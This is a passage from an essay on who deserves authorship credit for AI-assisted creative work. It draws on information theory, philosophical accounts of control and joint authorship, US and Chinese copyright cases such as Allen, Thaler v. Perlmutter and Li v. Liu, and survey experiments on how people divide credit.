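Ted Chiang didn't rule out making art with AI. He imagined an image generator that let someone type in tens of thousands of words over many sessions to control the picture in detail, and said that this person could deserve to be called an artist. He also discussed the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. His objection is mainly to getting a lot of output from a little instruction, which he saw as the main selling point of these systems.

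Counting choices has two weaknesses. It treats all choices as equal, although Gordon Lish's eleven words changed "One More Thing" more than most of the edits a copy editor makes in a whole book. It also gives no clear value to selection. Picking one draft out of 40 might count as one choice, or as 10,000, one for each word the writer accepted.

### The story in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures the information in a choice in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Two such choices pick one option out of four, and three pick one out of eight. In general, a choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂(*n*) bits, so picking one of 40 equally likely drafts carries about 5.3 bits.

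Text carries information too, but less than its length suggests, because much of it is predictable. After "Once upon a", almost everyone expects "time". In 1951 Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, had people guess passages of English one letter at a time and used the number of guesses to estimate how much each letter told them. His estimates for long passages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the sums for the example are easy:

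| Part of the work | Length | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | 200 words | about 1,000 bits |
| The choice of draft | 1 of 40 | about 5.3 bits |
| The rewritten passages | 500 words | about 2,500 bits |
| The whole story | 10,000 words | about 50,000 bits |

The writer supplied about 3,500 of the 50,000 bits, which is 7 per cent again because the method gives every word the same five bits. The calculation also counts the choice of draft, which is worth about as much as writing one word.

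The number of drafts limits how much information her choice can carry, even though she had to read 400,000 words to make it. To put as much information into the story by selection alone as she put into the brief, she would have needed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ drafts, a number with 302 digits. She could have contributed more information by choosing more often. If she had picked the best of 40 versions of each of 100 paragraphs, her choices would have carried about 530 bits. Film directors choose takes in roughly this way, shot by shot.

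The figures are only a rough illustration. The brief could have decided at most 1,000 bits, and fewer if the model ignored some of its instructions. The model's prose may also be more predictable than the English Shannon's subjects guessed, in which case the story carries fewer than 50,000 bits and the writer's share is larger.

More seriously, the number of bits doesn't measure importance. A page of random letters carries more than four times as many bits as a page of *Emma*. Adding "the narrator is the dead sister" to the brief would supply about 26 bits and change the meaning of every scene, while thousands of the model's bits went on choices few readers would notice, such as "shut" instead of "closed". The arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that the writer determined the details of the story, but it doesn't show whether she determined what matters most in it.

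### Reasons that change the work

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, published in September 2026, Yuxi Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's reasons shaped the way the work developed, and that neither the number of prompts nor having the final say settles who the author is.

Cao starts from "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about automated systems. It has two parts. The system must respond to people's reasons, which the literature calls tracking, and there must be somebody who understands the system and can answer for what it does, which it calls tracing. Cao thinks the first part needs changing for art, because artists often find out what they want only by seeing versions they don't want. The revised test has four conditions:

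1. Formation: the person's reasons can develop as the work does, and don't have to stay as they were in the first prompt.
2. Reflection: she considers new reasons and accepts or rejects them, instead of drifting towards whatever the system offers.
3. Effect: when her reasons change, the work changes direction as a result.
4. Redirection: she can reject what the system offers in a way that affects what comes next, and can take the work somewhere the system hasn't suggested.

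Cao also keeps a modest version of tracing, which requires the person to know roughly what the AI did and be able to answer for the main choices.

Cao's example of poor control is a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one, apparently as they wanted. The user may then change the wording, adjust the settings and choose among many more cats. But if the system's default style determines how they all look, the user's reasons have hardly affected the picture. The user may even come to prefer that style, in which case the system is shaping the user's taste.

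Suppose instead that a second writer starts a story about two sisters quarrelling over the sale of their mother's house. In one of the model's drafts, the younger sister pockets the mother's reading glasses. The writer hadn't thought of this, and it makes her realise that the quarrel is really about who was there when the mother died. She considers whether that makes a better story, decides it does, and has the model rewrite the earlier scenes so that the money hardly matters. The model keeps ending with a reconciliation. She rejects three of these endings and outlines her own, in which the elder sister finds the glasses and says nothing. Her work meets all four conditions, even though the best idea came from the model.

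The writer in the running example passes only in part. She may well have learned what she wanted by reading 40 drafts, but she could act on it only by choosing one and rewriting 500 words. What she learned had no effect on the remaining 9,500 words after she chose the draft. Cao's account allows for this mixed result, since a person can claim a share of the credit and is expected to explain how her judgment shaped that share.

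People can also make up their reasons afterwards. Someone who likes a picture can easily persuade herself that it is what she had in mind. Cao's third condition addresses this by counting a reason only if the work would have gone differently without it. That is the right requirement, though it is hard to check, and Cao acknowledges that a fluent person may explain her decisions well without having been in control. An artist who can say only that "something is wrong here" may have had much more control, if she keeps rejecting and revising until the work is right.

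The test suits some kinds of art better than others. Sol LeWitt wanted all the decisions made before anyone started drawing, so he didn't want reasons to develop during the work. Cao allows that different media call for different amounts of reflection, so LeWitt may still pass the test. Cao also presents the test as necessary for authorship but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

### Growing a picture

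Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, compare using Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from text, to gardening. They reject describing it as either an agent, like the illustrator a client hires, or a tool, like a brush, which is how people usually describe generative models.

They argue against the first description with an example in which one person pours a glass of wine and another photographs the splash. Neither controls the ripples, but nobody credits the wine for the photograph, so working without direct control isn't enough to earn credit. They reject the second because a tool that behaves unpredictably is normally broken. If a drum machine plays a different rhythm from the one its owner programmed, the owner will want it repaired, whereas Midjourney is supposed to be unpredictable.

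A gardener works with something that develops on its own. She can choose to grow sunflowers rather than pumpkins, but she can't fix the exact size and shape of a flower. She can cut back her roses to encourage more blooms, but has to wait to see whether it worked. A person using Midjourney similarly enters a prompt, waits, looks at the result and adjusts the prompt. Young and Terrone call this weak control, but they think it is enough for a person to leave a recognisable personal mark on the result. If they are right, Chiang sets the standard too high, because a gardener can be an artist while making very few of the "choices" that determine what a flower looks like.

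Young and Terrone consider the objection that Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint at his canvases, had no more control than someone using generative AI. They answer that a painter can choose to work unpredictably, whereas the AI user has no alternative. This was a reasonable description of Midjourney at the time, but it is less true of newer tools. Young and Terrone say that a user can't ask for a sunflower that takes up exactly a third of the picture, but some programs now let her draw a box where the sunflower should go.

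The gardening comparison describes working with a model over many rounds well, but the writer in the running example did very little of that. She sowed 40 identical seeds, chose the best plant and pruned a twentieth of it. The comparison also doesn't fit her readers, because a gardener's visitors know that nobody designed the petals, while readers of a short story normally assume that somebody chose the sentences.

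In 1984 the painter Chapman Kelley planted two huge ovals of wildflowers in a Chicago park, and he sued after the park authorities made the garden smaller. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) a federal appeals court held that he had no copyright in it, because authors must be human and "works owing their form to the forces of nature cannot be copyrighted". The U.S. Copyright Office now relies on this case against people who claim copyright in a model's output.

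### Rolling the dice again

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may write a story about two sisters and a house, as long as they don't copy another writer's sentences. American officials deciding who owns a picture or story that a model produced therefore have to ask whether the prompt determined the expression or only supplied the idea.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give people enough control to count as authors, at least with the technology generally available at the time. Many prompters had argued that they revise their prompts repeatedly. The Office replied that revising and resubmitting a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of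 AI*, quotes the Office's conclusion that the final output reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

Some commenters had proposed what the Office calls "authorship by adoption". As the law firm Schwabe explains, the idea is that a person who picks the output closest to her vision from many shows enough judgment to deserve copyright. The Office rejected this too. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* likens adoption to claiming copyright in something one has found.

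The phrase about dice describes the writer in the running example almost exactly. She submitted the same brief each time and got 40 different drafts, and no draft gave her any more influence over the next. The phrase is less accurate for someone who revises the prompt, because asking for a colder sister makes a colder sister more likely, while nothing a dice player learns changes the odds. How much control this adds depends on how reliably the model follows the revised prompt.

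The Office didn't object to chance in itself. According to the Copyright Alliance, it distinguished prompting from Pollock's method because Pollock was still mainly responsible for carrying out his idea. It also accepted that people keep copyright in their own work when it remains visible in an output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic picture called *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered the parts that came from the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves, but not the realistic lips or the lighting.

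One of the Office's examples suggests a way to test how much a prompt has decided. Someone gave Midjourney the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" and got twelve pictures. All showed a green ceramic jug in the shape of an owl, but the jug's outline, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes varied. Only what stayed the same can be credited to the prompt, and the writer could apply this test to her 40 drafts. If two sisters quarrel in all of them, the quarrel is probably hers. If the heroine is a nurse in one and a surveyor in another, her job was a matter of chance. If every draft opens with rain that the writer didn't ask for, the rain may come from the model.

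### Allen and the photographer

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view in court. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he used Midjourney in 2022 to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it as wholly his work, and he sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the plaintiff made his image with Midjourney. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He had it make variations on one of them, chose one he found acceptable, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. The Office was willing to register his Photoshop changes if he disclaimed the rest, but he refused.

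Allen's 624 prompts produced four images each, or 2,496 in total. Choosing one of them conveys about 11 bits of information, roughly as much as writing two words. If he was only generating random variations, that choice is all his persistence added to his final prompt. The Office says the record contains no evidence that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. But Allen may have learned from them and written a much better final prompt. Nobody can check, because he won't disclose his prompts, and his side compared doing so to explaining a magic trick.

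Allen did say what kinds of thing his prompts covered, including the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. The Office considers these to be ideas, and notes that he didn't claim to have specified the number of people in the picture, their dresses or where the light comes from. It relies on the rule from the dispute over *Third World America* that an author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression. It compares Allen to a collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts.

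Allen's side cites *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in photographs. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a printing company had copied the portrait. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the camera. The court disagreed because of the choices Sarony had made in staging the picture. Allen argues that if using a camera doesn't prevent a photographer from being an author, using Midjourney shouldn't prevent him from being one.

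The Office agrees that an author can use a machine and needn't produce the work by hand. But in its reading, photographers have copyright only in what they decided, such as the pose and the lighting, and it says that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts amounts to posing a sitter or arranging draperies. Allen's strongest point may be about Sarony's studio. His lawyers cite a law review article saying that Sarony left staging the scene and operating the camera to assistants. The Office replies that the Supreme Court didn't consider what the assistants did. That is a sound answer about what the ruling means, but if the article is right, the Court credited one man with decisions that others had made, in a founding case on authorship by machine.

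The two sides also disagree about accidents. In *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings, the judges remarked that if a clap of thunder jolted an engraver's hand, he could adopt the resulting variation as his own. Allen takes this to mean that an artist can adopt results he didn't control. The Office says the remark covers only an artist's own accidents, like Apelles's sponge, and doesn't let anyone adopt expression that came from elsewhere. The Office seems right, and Allen concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. His case is stronger if it rests on how his prompts affected the picture.

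The picture also dates from 2022, when a user could only accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office acknowledges that models released since early 2025 let people edit an image step by step in plain English, and says that the case doesn't concern them. Even a complete victory for the Office would therefore leave open how to treat images edited this way.

Allen's case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. An American appeals court has already held, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that an author must be human, but nobody in that case had claimed a human contribution. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) predicts that the Allen ruling will be the first to address directly how much human direction is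 enough. A victory for Allen might be limited, since the court is reviewing whether the Office acted lawfully and might only tell it to reconsider his application.

Ankit Sahni, who sued in California in May 2026, may have a stronger case. He photographed a sunset over a building and had a program render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. As in *Rose Enigma*, the model started from an image the person supplied. Sahni decided where the building stood in the picture, whereas Allen had to take whatever composition Midjourney generated.

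### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court had reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu*. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used the picture to illustrate a poem, without permission and with the watermark removed. The court held that Li had copyright in the picture and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

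The judges relied on how Li had made the picture. Li wrote a long list of prompts for what should and should not appear, and set the program's parameters. After seeing the first result, Li changed individual prompts and settings until satisfied. The court thought these steps reflected Li's own aesthetic choices and judgment. It also observed that people put less into a work as their tools become more intelligent, but did not see this as a reason to stop using copyright to encourage people.

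The U.S. Copyright Office would probably say that Li, too, had supplied ideas and accepted an interpretation of them. Both the Office and the Beijing court require a person to shape the expression, but the Office wants the person to have determined much more of the detail. The court accepted that Li had done enough by choosing and adjusting the features of the picture, even though the program drew every line.

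Li's adjustments also showed control better than Allen's 624 prompts did, because the court could see the effect of a particular change. The writer of the 10,000-word story never changed her brief between drafts, so she has no similar evidence for the 9,500 words she left alone, and even the Beijing court might hesitate to call her their author. Under the American approach, her claim would probably cover little more than the 500 words she rewrote. If she had assembled the story from several drafts, it might also cover the arrangement. The Office took this view of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book for which Kashtanova wrote the text, generated the images with Midjourney and arranged them in panels. It registered the text and the arrangement but none of the individual images.

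## Who is credited for what the machine decides

The US Copyright Office registered Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but recognized no author for its individual AI-generated pictures. If a human illustrator had drawn them from Kashtanova's descriptions, the illustrator would have been their author and might well have gone to court to establish that.

Richard Guino's family, Auguste Maquet and Jefri Aalmuhammed all claimed credit for work that carried someone else's name. Such claims are a nuisance to the named person, but they help to measure what that person contributed. The French courts credited Guino with what Renoir had accepted but not dictated, and Renoir with the rest.

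A generative model doesn't claim credit for its contributions. Suppose readers of the invented story keep praising the moment when the heroine finds a train ticket in her dead mother's coat, for a journey the following week. The writer's brief didn't mention a ticket, and the scene isn't among the 500 words she rewrote. If a ghostwriter had thought of it, he might one day shout at the television, as J. R. Moehringer did. Here there is no ghostwriter, so nobody has as strong a reason to challenge the byline.

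Credit for the ticket could go to the writer, to nobody, to the model, or to a larger group that includes the model's developers and the people whose writing it learned from. The byline would be different in each case, so it helps to give the writer a name, such as Ruth Hale.

### The pianist and the piano

The artist Mario Klingemann thinks the credit belongs to the user. If you heard someone playing the piano, he says, would you ask "Is the piano the artist?" *From Tools to Authors* (Arielli, 2024) also quotes him as saying that a complicated mechanism doesn't change the roles, and that his neural networks are perhaps his brushes. On this view, "by Ruth Hale" is the right byline, and she deserves the praise for the ticket.

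The best argument for crediting the user with what the machine decides is that tools have long made decisions for their users. A modern phone sets the exposure and colour balance by itself, and people still credit the photographer. Photographers also get credit for pictures full of things they didn't decide, such as the shape of a cloud. If they still get credit despite all this, a defender of the user can ask why someone using a language model shouldn't.

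Viewers admire a photographer for catching the cloud, not for designing it. Hale can accept that kind of praise for noticing a good scene among 40 drafts, but readers who praise the ticket usually mean that it was clever to think of it.

A piano doesn't supply the tune, so a closer musical comparison for AI-assisted work is the Arca Musarithmica, a device for people who couldn't compose, which the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher described in 1650. Its strips carried ready-made rhythms, melodic fragments and harmonic progressions. The user chose the mood and metre, combined the strips according to Kircher's instructions, and got a piece that she couldn't have predicted. If a listener admired the melody, the user would have been wrong to take all the credit, since Kircher had supplied its fragments.

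The comparison with a piano suits Klingemann better than it suits most users. According to Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, he coded the algorithm for his installation *Memories of Passersby I* (2018) himself and trained it on thousands of portraits from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries, which is more like building a piano than typing a brief. But the comparison doesn't match how he talks about Botto, an art project he created whose community votes on its images. Arielli reports that he calls himself its guardian and likens the project to releasing a child into the world.

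Whether a model is a tool depends partly on how someone uses it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed six levels of autonomy for AI, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the system acts as an independent agent. A program that corrects grammar is at level 1. Arielli puts image generators at level 3, "collaborator", when an artist refines and combines their output, and keeps level 4 for systems that handle most of the creative execution after a person supplies a theme. Hale could use the same model at level 1 to check her spelling, where the piano comparison is right, and at level 4 to write her story.

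### Leaving the credit unclaimed

Trogdon and others allow that a whole film or comic may lack an author, so part of a story could lack one too. On this view, nobody thought of the ticket. The brief made a story about a bereaved family likely, the model's training made a detail like the ticket likely, and the ticket in particular came up by chance.

American copyright practice already comes close to this. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, describes *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, the first picture made entirely of AI-generated material that the Copyright Office agreed to register. Kent Kiersey generated an image with Stable Diffusion, then erased and adjusted parts of it. The Office first refused to register it, but in January 2025 it accepted that he had selected, coordinated and arranged the material. His copyright covers only that arrangement,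 because the Office treats the generated material as having no author.

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, object that this leaves a gap. They imagine Jake, who types "cat on a mat" into Stable Diffusion and takes the first of the four pictures it returns. He has no ideas about the composition, colours or style. They argue that credit for the picture, however little, must go somewhere, and that Jake has done too little to deserve all of it. If he had asked his artistic friend Jana instead, she would have looked at some cat pictures, sketched a few versions she thought he would like, and got the credit. They think that refusing the program credit for a similar contribution assumes in advance that only people can be creators.

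It isn't obvious, however, that someone must always get credit. Nobody gets credit for a sunset, and none is missing. Credit is missing only if somebody achieved something, and whether anybody did is the point in dispute. Still, the story about Jana shows that anyone who treats her differently from the program needs a reason. Most philosophical accounts of authorship offer the reason that Jana meant the cat to look a certain way.

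A harder problem for the answer that nobody thought of the ticket is that it leaves out earlier novelists. A story, unlike a sunset, depends on other people's work, and the model could supply the ticket only because many novelists had already written about what the dead leave in their pockets.

Hale's title page would need two lines, perhaps "Brief, selection and revisions by Ruth Hale" and "Remaining text generated by a language model". These credits would be accurate, but they would not tell a reader who thought of the ticket. That matters more for some works than others. Arielli observes that people enjoy background music and decorative patterns without caring who made them, but wonder what Jackson Pollock felt when they stand in front of one of his paintings. Many readers of a story about a mother's death would also wonder what its writer felt.

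### Sharing it with the people behind the model

Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with *The Electrician*, a picture of two women, then revealed that he had made it with the image generator DALL-E 2 and refused the award. Vlaad argues that pictures like this have joint authors. Eldagsen didn't design the system, and its developers couldn't have produced the picture without his prompt. (A composer who lets dice choose the notes, by contrast, both makes the rules and applies them.) Vlaad therefore adopts Mag Uidhir's idea that two parties can together be the author of something that neither authors alone.

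This would make the byline "Ruth Hale and the developers of the model". The argument relies on each party being necessary, but being necessary didn't make the producer of *Casino Royale* its author. Mag Uidhir also requires an author's intentions to shape the work, and the developers had none about a bereaved heroine. Arielli compares them to an artist's teacher, who provides knowledge but doesn't own the pupil's paintings. The argument would also make them co-authors of millions of works by strangers, including some they would hate.

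Vlaad also suggests treating the image generator itself as a work of art by its developers, somewhat like a video game, and the pictures as the result of the audience playing it. This seems fairer because it credits the developers with what they actually made.

Khosrowi and colleagues also exclude developers from the group that creates a particular picture, because they consider the developers' contribution too indirect. But they hold developers responsible for a system's general tendencies. If Jake's innocent prompt returned pictures full of racist stereotypes, it would be implausible to blame him alone.

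For everyone else, Khosrowi and colleagues recommend sharing credit in varying degrees. They compare contributions on a set of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. The table applies these features to the invented story.

| Feature of the contribution | Ruth Hale | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: would the story differ without it? | Yes, in its subject and in 500 words | Yes, almost everywhere |
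| Control: who could make it come out one way rather than another? | Hale, over the outline | The model, over most sentences |
| Originality: did it add anything new? | That depends on the brief | Perhaps the ticket |
| Time and effort | About 27 hours, if she read every draft | Some computing |
| Leadership: did it serve a specific aim? | Yes, loosely | No, for lack of intentions |
| Independence: did it need detailed guidance? | No | Only a little |
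| Directness: did it shape this particular story? | Yes | Yes |

The 27 hours assume that she read 400,000 words at 250 a minute. Khosrowi and colleagues themselves call time and effort a crude measure.

In their view, a user who gets exactly the picture she wanted at the first attempt, even by luck, still has control if she would have corrected a wrong one. This doesn't help Hale with the ticket, because she had no expectation about the mother's coat that the draft could have failed to meet.

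The framework is less settled about stories than the table suggests. Khosrowi and colleagues imagine a novelist, Jayani, who asks ChatGPT for a plot and follows it faithfully in her own prose. They give the model a share in creating the novel, but wonder whether people would see it as a mere tool if Jayani wrote the plan and the model wrote the book. The reversed case is nearly Hale's, and the history of Nancy Drew suggests they wouldn't, since Mildred Wirt Benson's admirers didn't treat her as a mere tool of Edward Stratemeyer.

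### Sharing it with the people it learned from

The novelists behind the ticket have a better claim than the developers in one respect, since some of them wrote about coats and pockets. Khosrowi and colleagues propose testing such claims by removing a person's work from the training data, retraining the model, and seeing whether it can still produce the same thing. A man who once posted 27 photographs of his cat would fail, because the model could produce the same thing without them. An artist who spent years developing a distinctive style would pass, at least when someone asks for a picture in that style, and would be a distant co-creator of the result.

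One complaint shows how the test might work. Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, said that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had answered a short request with large chunks of his copyrighted code. Copilot's chief architect replied that the code was similar but different. If the model could not have produced anything as good without Davis's code, he has a strong claim to a share of the credit, even for a version that differs from his. Finding out would require retraining the model without his code, which nobody does to settle a dispute, so in practice people have to judge by resemblance.

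If the ticket comes from one novel, that novel's author deserves the credit, and Hale may have a plagiarism problem. If it draws on thousands of books, no single writer has much of a claim. If a million writers shared credit equally for the model's 9,500 words, each would get less than a hundredth of a word.

Arielli describes a broader version of this answer, in which the author is the whole culture that the model learned from and the user merely passes it on. Its defenders can point out that every writer recombines what others have written, but people still distinguish Jane Austen's contribution to *Emma* from what she had read. If everybody is credited for everything, we can't distinguish Hale's 500 words from the rest.

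The natural way to share credit is a list like the one at the end of a film. It would name Hale for the brief, the choice and the revisions, and the model for the draft, with a general acknowledgement of the writers in the model's training data, whom Hale couldn't name. Such a list would record who made the story but not who its author is. Khosrowi and colleagues accept this limit. They think a student who works ChatGPT's paragraphs into an essay may be one of its creators without being its author, because an essay's author has to understand and control the argument.

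### Giving it to the model

Someone impressed by the story about Jana may go further and put the model's name first, with "edited by Ruth Hale" underneath. Most people would call a human assistant the author if the assistant had written the same 9,500 words.

The usual objection is that a model doesn't intend anything. Khosrowi and colleagues concede this, which is why they deny the model leadership. The claim was fairly safe for the image generators of 2024, but is more open to argument for systems that plan a long task, revise the plan and carry it out. A model that worked out the mother's last week before it wrote the coat scene would have done something like what a novelist does. The ticket isn't enough to show whether the model meant something by it, because that is a question about minds.

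Credit also earns people money, encourages them and makes them careful, and it isn't obvious that it can do the same for a model. Naming the model could still inform readers, since those who know its habits would know what sort of prose to expect.

Under American law, a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture that he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld its decision in March 2025.

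The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions on authors. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. A machine has no life, family or signature, and the judges added that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". They didn't treat any one provision as decisive. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, were authors in law although they couldn't own their copyrights. In the judges' view, the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human.

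Thaler replied that companies can already be the authors of what their staff produce. The judges answered that under the Act an employer is "considered" the author, a wording that presupposes that a person created the work first.

This is a convincing reading of the Act, and it also shows why the case settles so little outside the law. The Act treats a company as the author of its employee's drawing, regardless of whose mind shaped it. Congress could extend the same treatment to machines without changing anything about how they make pictures. The judges left questions about more capable machines, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*, to Congress and the Copyright Office.

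The judges also cited the 1978 report of a national commission, which called the computer "like a camera or a typewriter, ... an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. Klingemann's view has a long history in American law. It poorly describes a system that comes up with a train ticket unprompted, but the judges needed the report only as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" when it passed the Copyright Act in 1976.

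Thaler later argued that he was the author himself, because he had built the machine and used it. The judges refused to consider this, since he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office. That is a pity, because Vlaad treats the developer and the user as joint authors, and Thaler was both.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The justices gave no reasons, and a refusal to hear an appeal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. The refusal therefore doesn't support Bomboy's (2026) statement, in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, that the justices agreed with the government. The government had told them that the case raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author, not whether people can register works they make with AI.

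Ladhani reports that Ankit Sahni's application for the sunset picture listed RAGHAV, the painting app he had used, as one of the picture's authors. The Office rejected the application in 2023, mainly because the app had determined where many of the expressive elements went.

### "Via Midjourney"

Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he signed "Jason M Allen via Midjourney". The judges said afterwards that they would still have given him the prize had they known he used AI. Cross uses the case to ask what people achieve when they make art with AI, which may be easier to answer than who owns each part of the result. The question comes from the philosopher Denis Dutton, who argued that a forger achieves something but misrepresents what it is.

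Cross thinks most discussions take for granted a "production paradigm", in which the work is the finished picture, the model is either a tool or a collaborator, and the artist's achievement lies in guiding the process to that result. Cross finds both comparisons imperfect. A photographer can in principle know exactly what a filter will do to a picture, but a user can't know exactly what a prompt will produce. Collaborators need a kind of autonomy that many philosophers think models lack. Under this paradigm, the more Midjourney contributed, the less credit Allen seems to deserve, and Cross suspects that this explains much of the anger at his victory.

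Cross also describes an "exploration paradigm", in which the work is the artist's investigation of how a model represents things, and the pictures document it. Cross compares this to Marina Abramović's *Rhythm 0* (1974), in which she laid out 72 objects, including flowers, blades and a gun, and let the audience use them on her as they wished for six hours. The audience's actions were not hers, but she had set up the situation that revealed them.

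For *Critically Extant* (2022), the artist Sofia Crespo had an image generator depict endangered species. Its picture of the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey, didn't look like a fish because so few pictures of the species exist online. Nobody needs credit for designing the inaccurate image. Crespo wanted people to see the inaccuracy, and looking for it was her idea.

Cross admits that a model can't literally participate as Abramović's audience did, and that many works belong to both paradigms. The larger limit is that few people aim to explore. Allen wanted a beautiful picture and won a prize for one. Cross recommends exploration partly because it offers artists more. That is a good reason to try it, but it doesn't change what Allen was doing when he entered the fair.

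Hale would be taking the advice if she published all 40 drafts, as Sol LeWitt might have done, to show the model's assumptions about families. The machine's decisions would then be her subject, and "by Ruth Hale" wouldn't mislead anyone. Allen's formula is more honest than her name alone for the single story, which she published for its characters and prose. But readers who see "Ruth Hale via" a model learn only that the story came through a machine, and still can't tell whether the ticket was her idea.

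## How readers and viewers assign credit in experiments

Researchers can measure how much credit people would give Ruth Hale for the train ticket, though whether she deserves it is open to argument. Some researchers have described a collaboration and asked people to divide the credit. Others have had people write with a model and then asked them whose text it was.

### Sharing credit with a colleague or a machine

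He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 people at IBM, where all three authors work. Respondents imagined writing something for their job with a partner, which was a colleague for 78 of them and an AI system for the other 77. They then said who should get authorship credit if the partner had made various contributions. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship. The table gives the average scores for seven of the contributions.

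| What the partner did | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Introduced new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about as much as the respondent | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the respondent's notes into prose | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote everything except a few sentences | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Wrote the whole text, when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the whole text, without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

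The AI system got less credit than the colleague for most contributions, by up to about two-thirds of a point. The differences for new ideas, for turning notes into prose and in the last row could be due to chance.

Hale wrote 500 words and left the rest to the model, so her case is closest to the fifth row. The average answer there barely crosses the researchers' 0.5 cutoff between equal and primary authorship, making the model the primary author and her the secondary one. Individual answers varied a lot, so many respondents probably gave someone in her position at least an equal share.

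Respondents also gave more credit to a partner who supplied or developed content than to one who polished the prose. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of people editing images with AI, similarly concludes from earlier research that people don't judge a contribution by its amount alone.

The last two rows are relevant to the comparison with a client who commissions a picture. When a colleague had written the whole text, it made no clear difference to the credit whether the respondent had asked for it. The AI system got significantly less credit for a text the respondent had requested than for one it had produced unprompted. Asking for a text therefore earned respondents some credit, but only when they had asked an AI system.

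Many respondents explained the difference by pointing to things only a person can do. One wrote that the AI would not have produced the article "without my drive in the process". Others said somebody has to decide to publish, and that readers may want to contact the author. One thought attribution exists to settle who gets paid, so machines don't need it. Some made comparisons with other creative work. One pointed out that books name their editors, but not as authors. Another said songwriters get credit for changing a certain amount of a song, but not for changing a couple of words.

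Every point on the scale divides all the credit between the respondent and the AI system, so respondents who gave the AI system less credit had to give themselves more. They could answer "unsure", but they couldn't say that nobody deserved credit for part of the text.

### Judging someone else's novel

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, avoided this problem by asking about the writer and the assistant separately. They gave 602 people a scenario in which either a person or an AI system gave a writer a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel. Participants judged how far the writer was the novel's author and creator and how responsible the writer was for it, then made the same judgments about the assistant.

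The writer's ratings fell as the amount of help grew, and it made no difference whether the help came from a person or an AI system. But a human assistant got more credit than an AI system for the same help.

If both results are right, some of the credit disappears when an AI system replaces a human assistant, because the assistant's credit shrinks and the writer's doesn't grow. One would expect this from people who think nobody came up with the ticket. There could still be a difference that didn't show up among 602 people, but it would have to be modest.

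The IBM respondents, by contrast, took more credit when their partner was an AI system. Their scale may have forced this result. Or the difference may arise because they were judging their own imagined work, while participants in the novel study were judging a stranger's. People may feel entitled to credit for what a machine adds to their own work but not give others the same credit. Asking the IBM respondents about each party separately would help show which explanation is right.

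Formosa and colleagues also found that people thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help. Their results give no sign that people think less of a novelist for getting help from AI rather than a person, so any double standard doesn't seem to be about how much the writer did.

### Credit and blame

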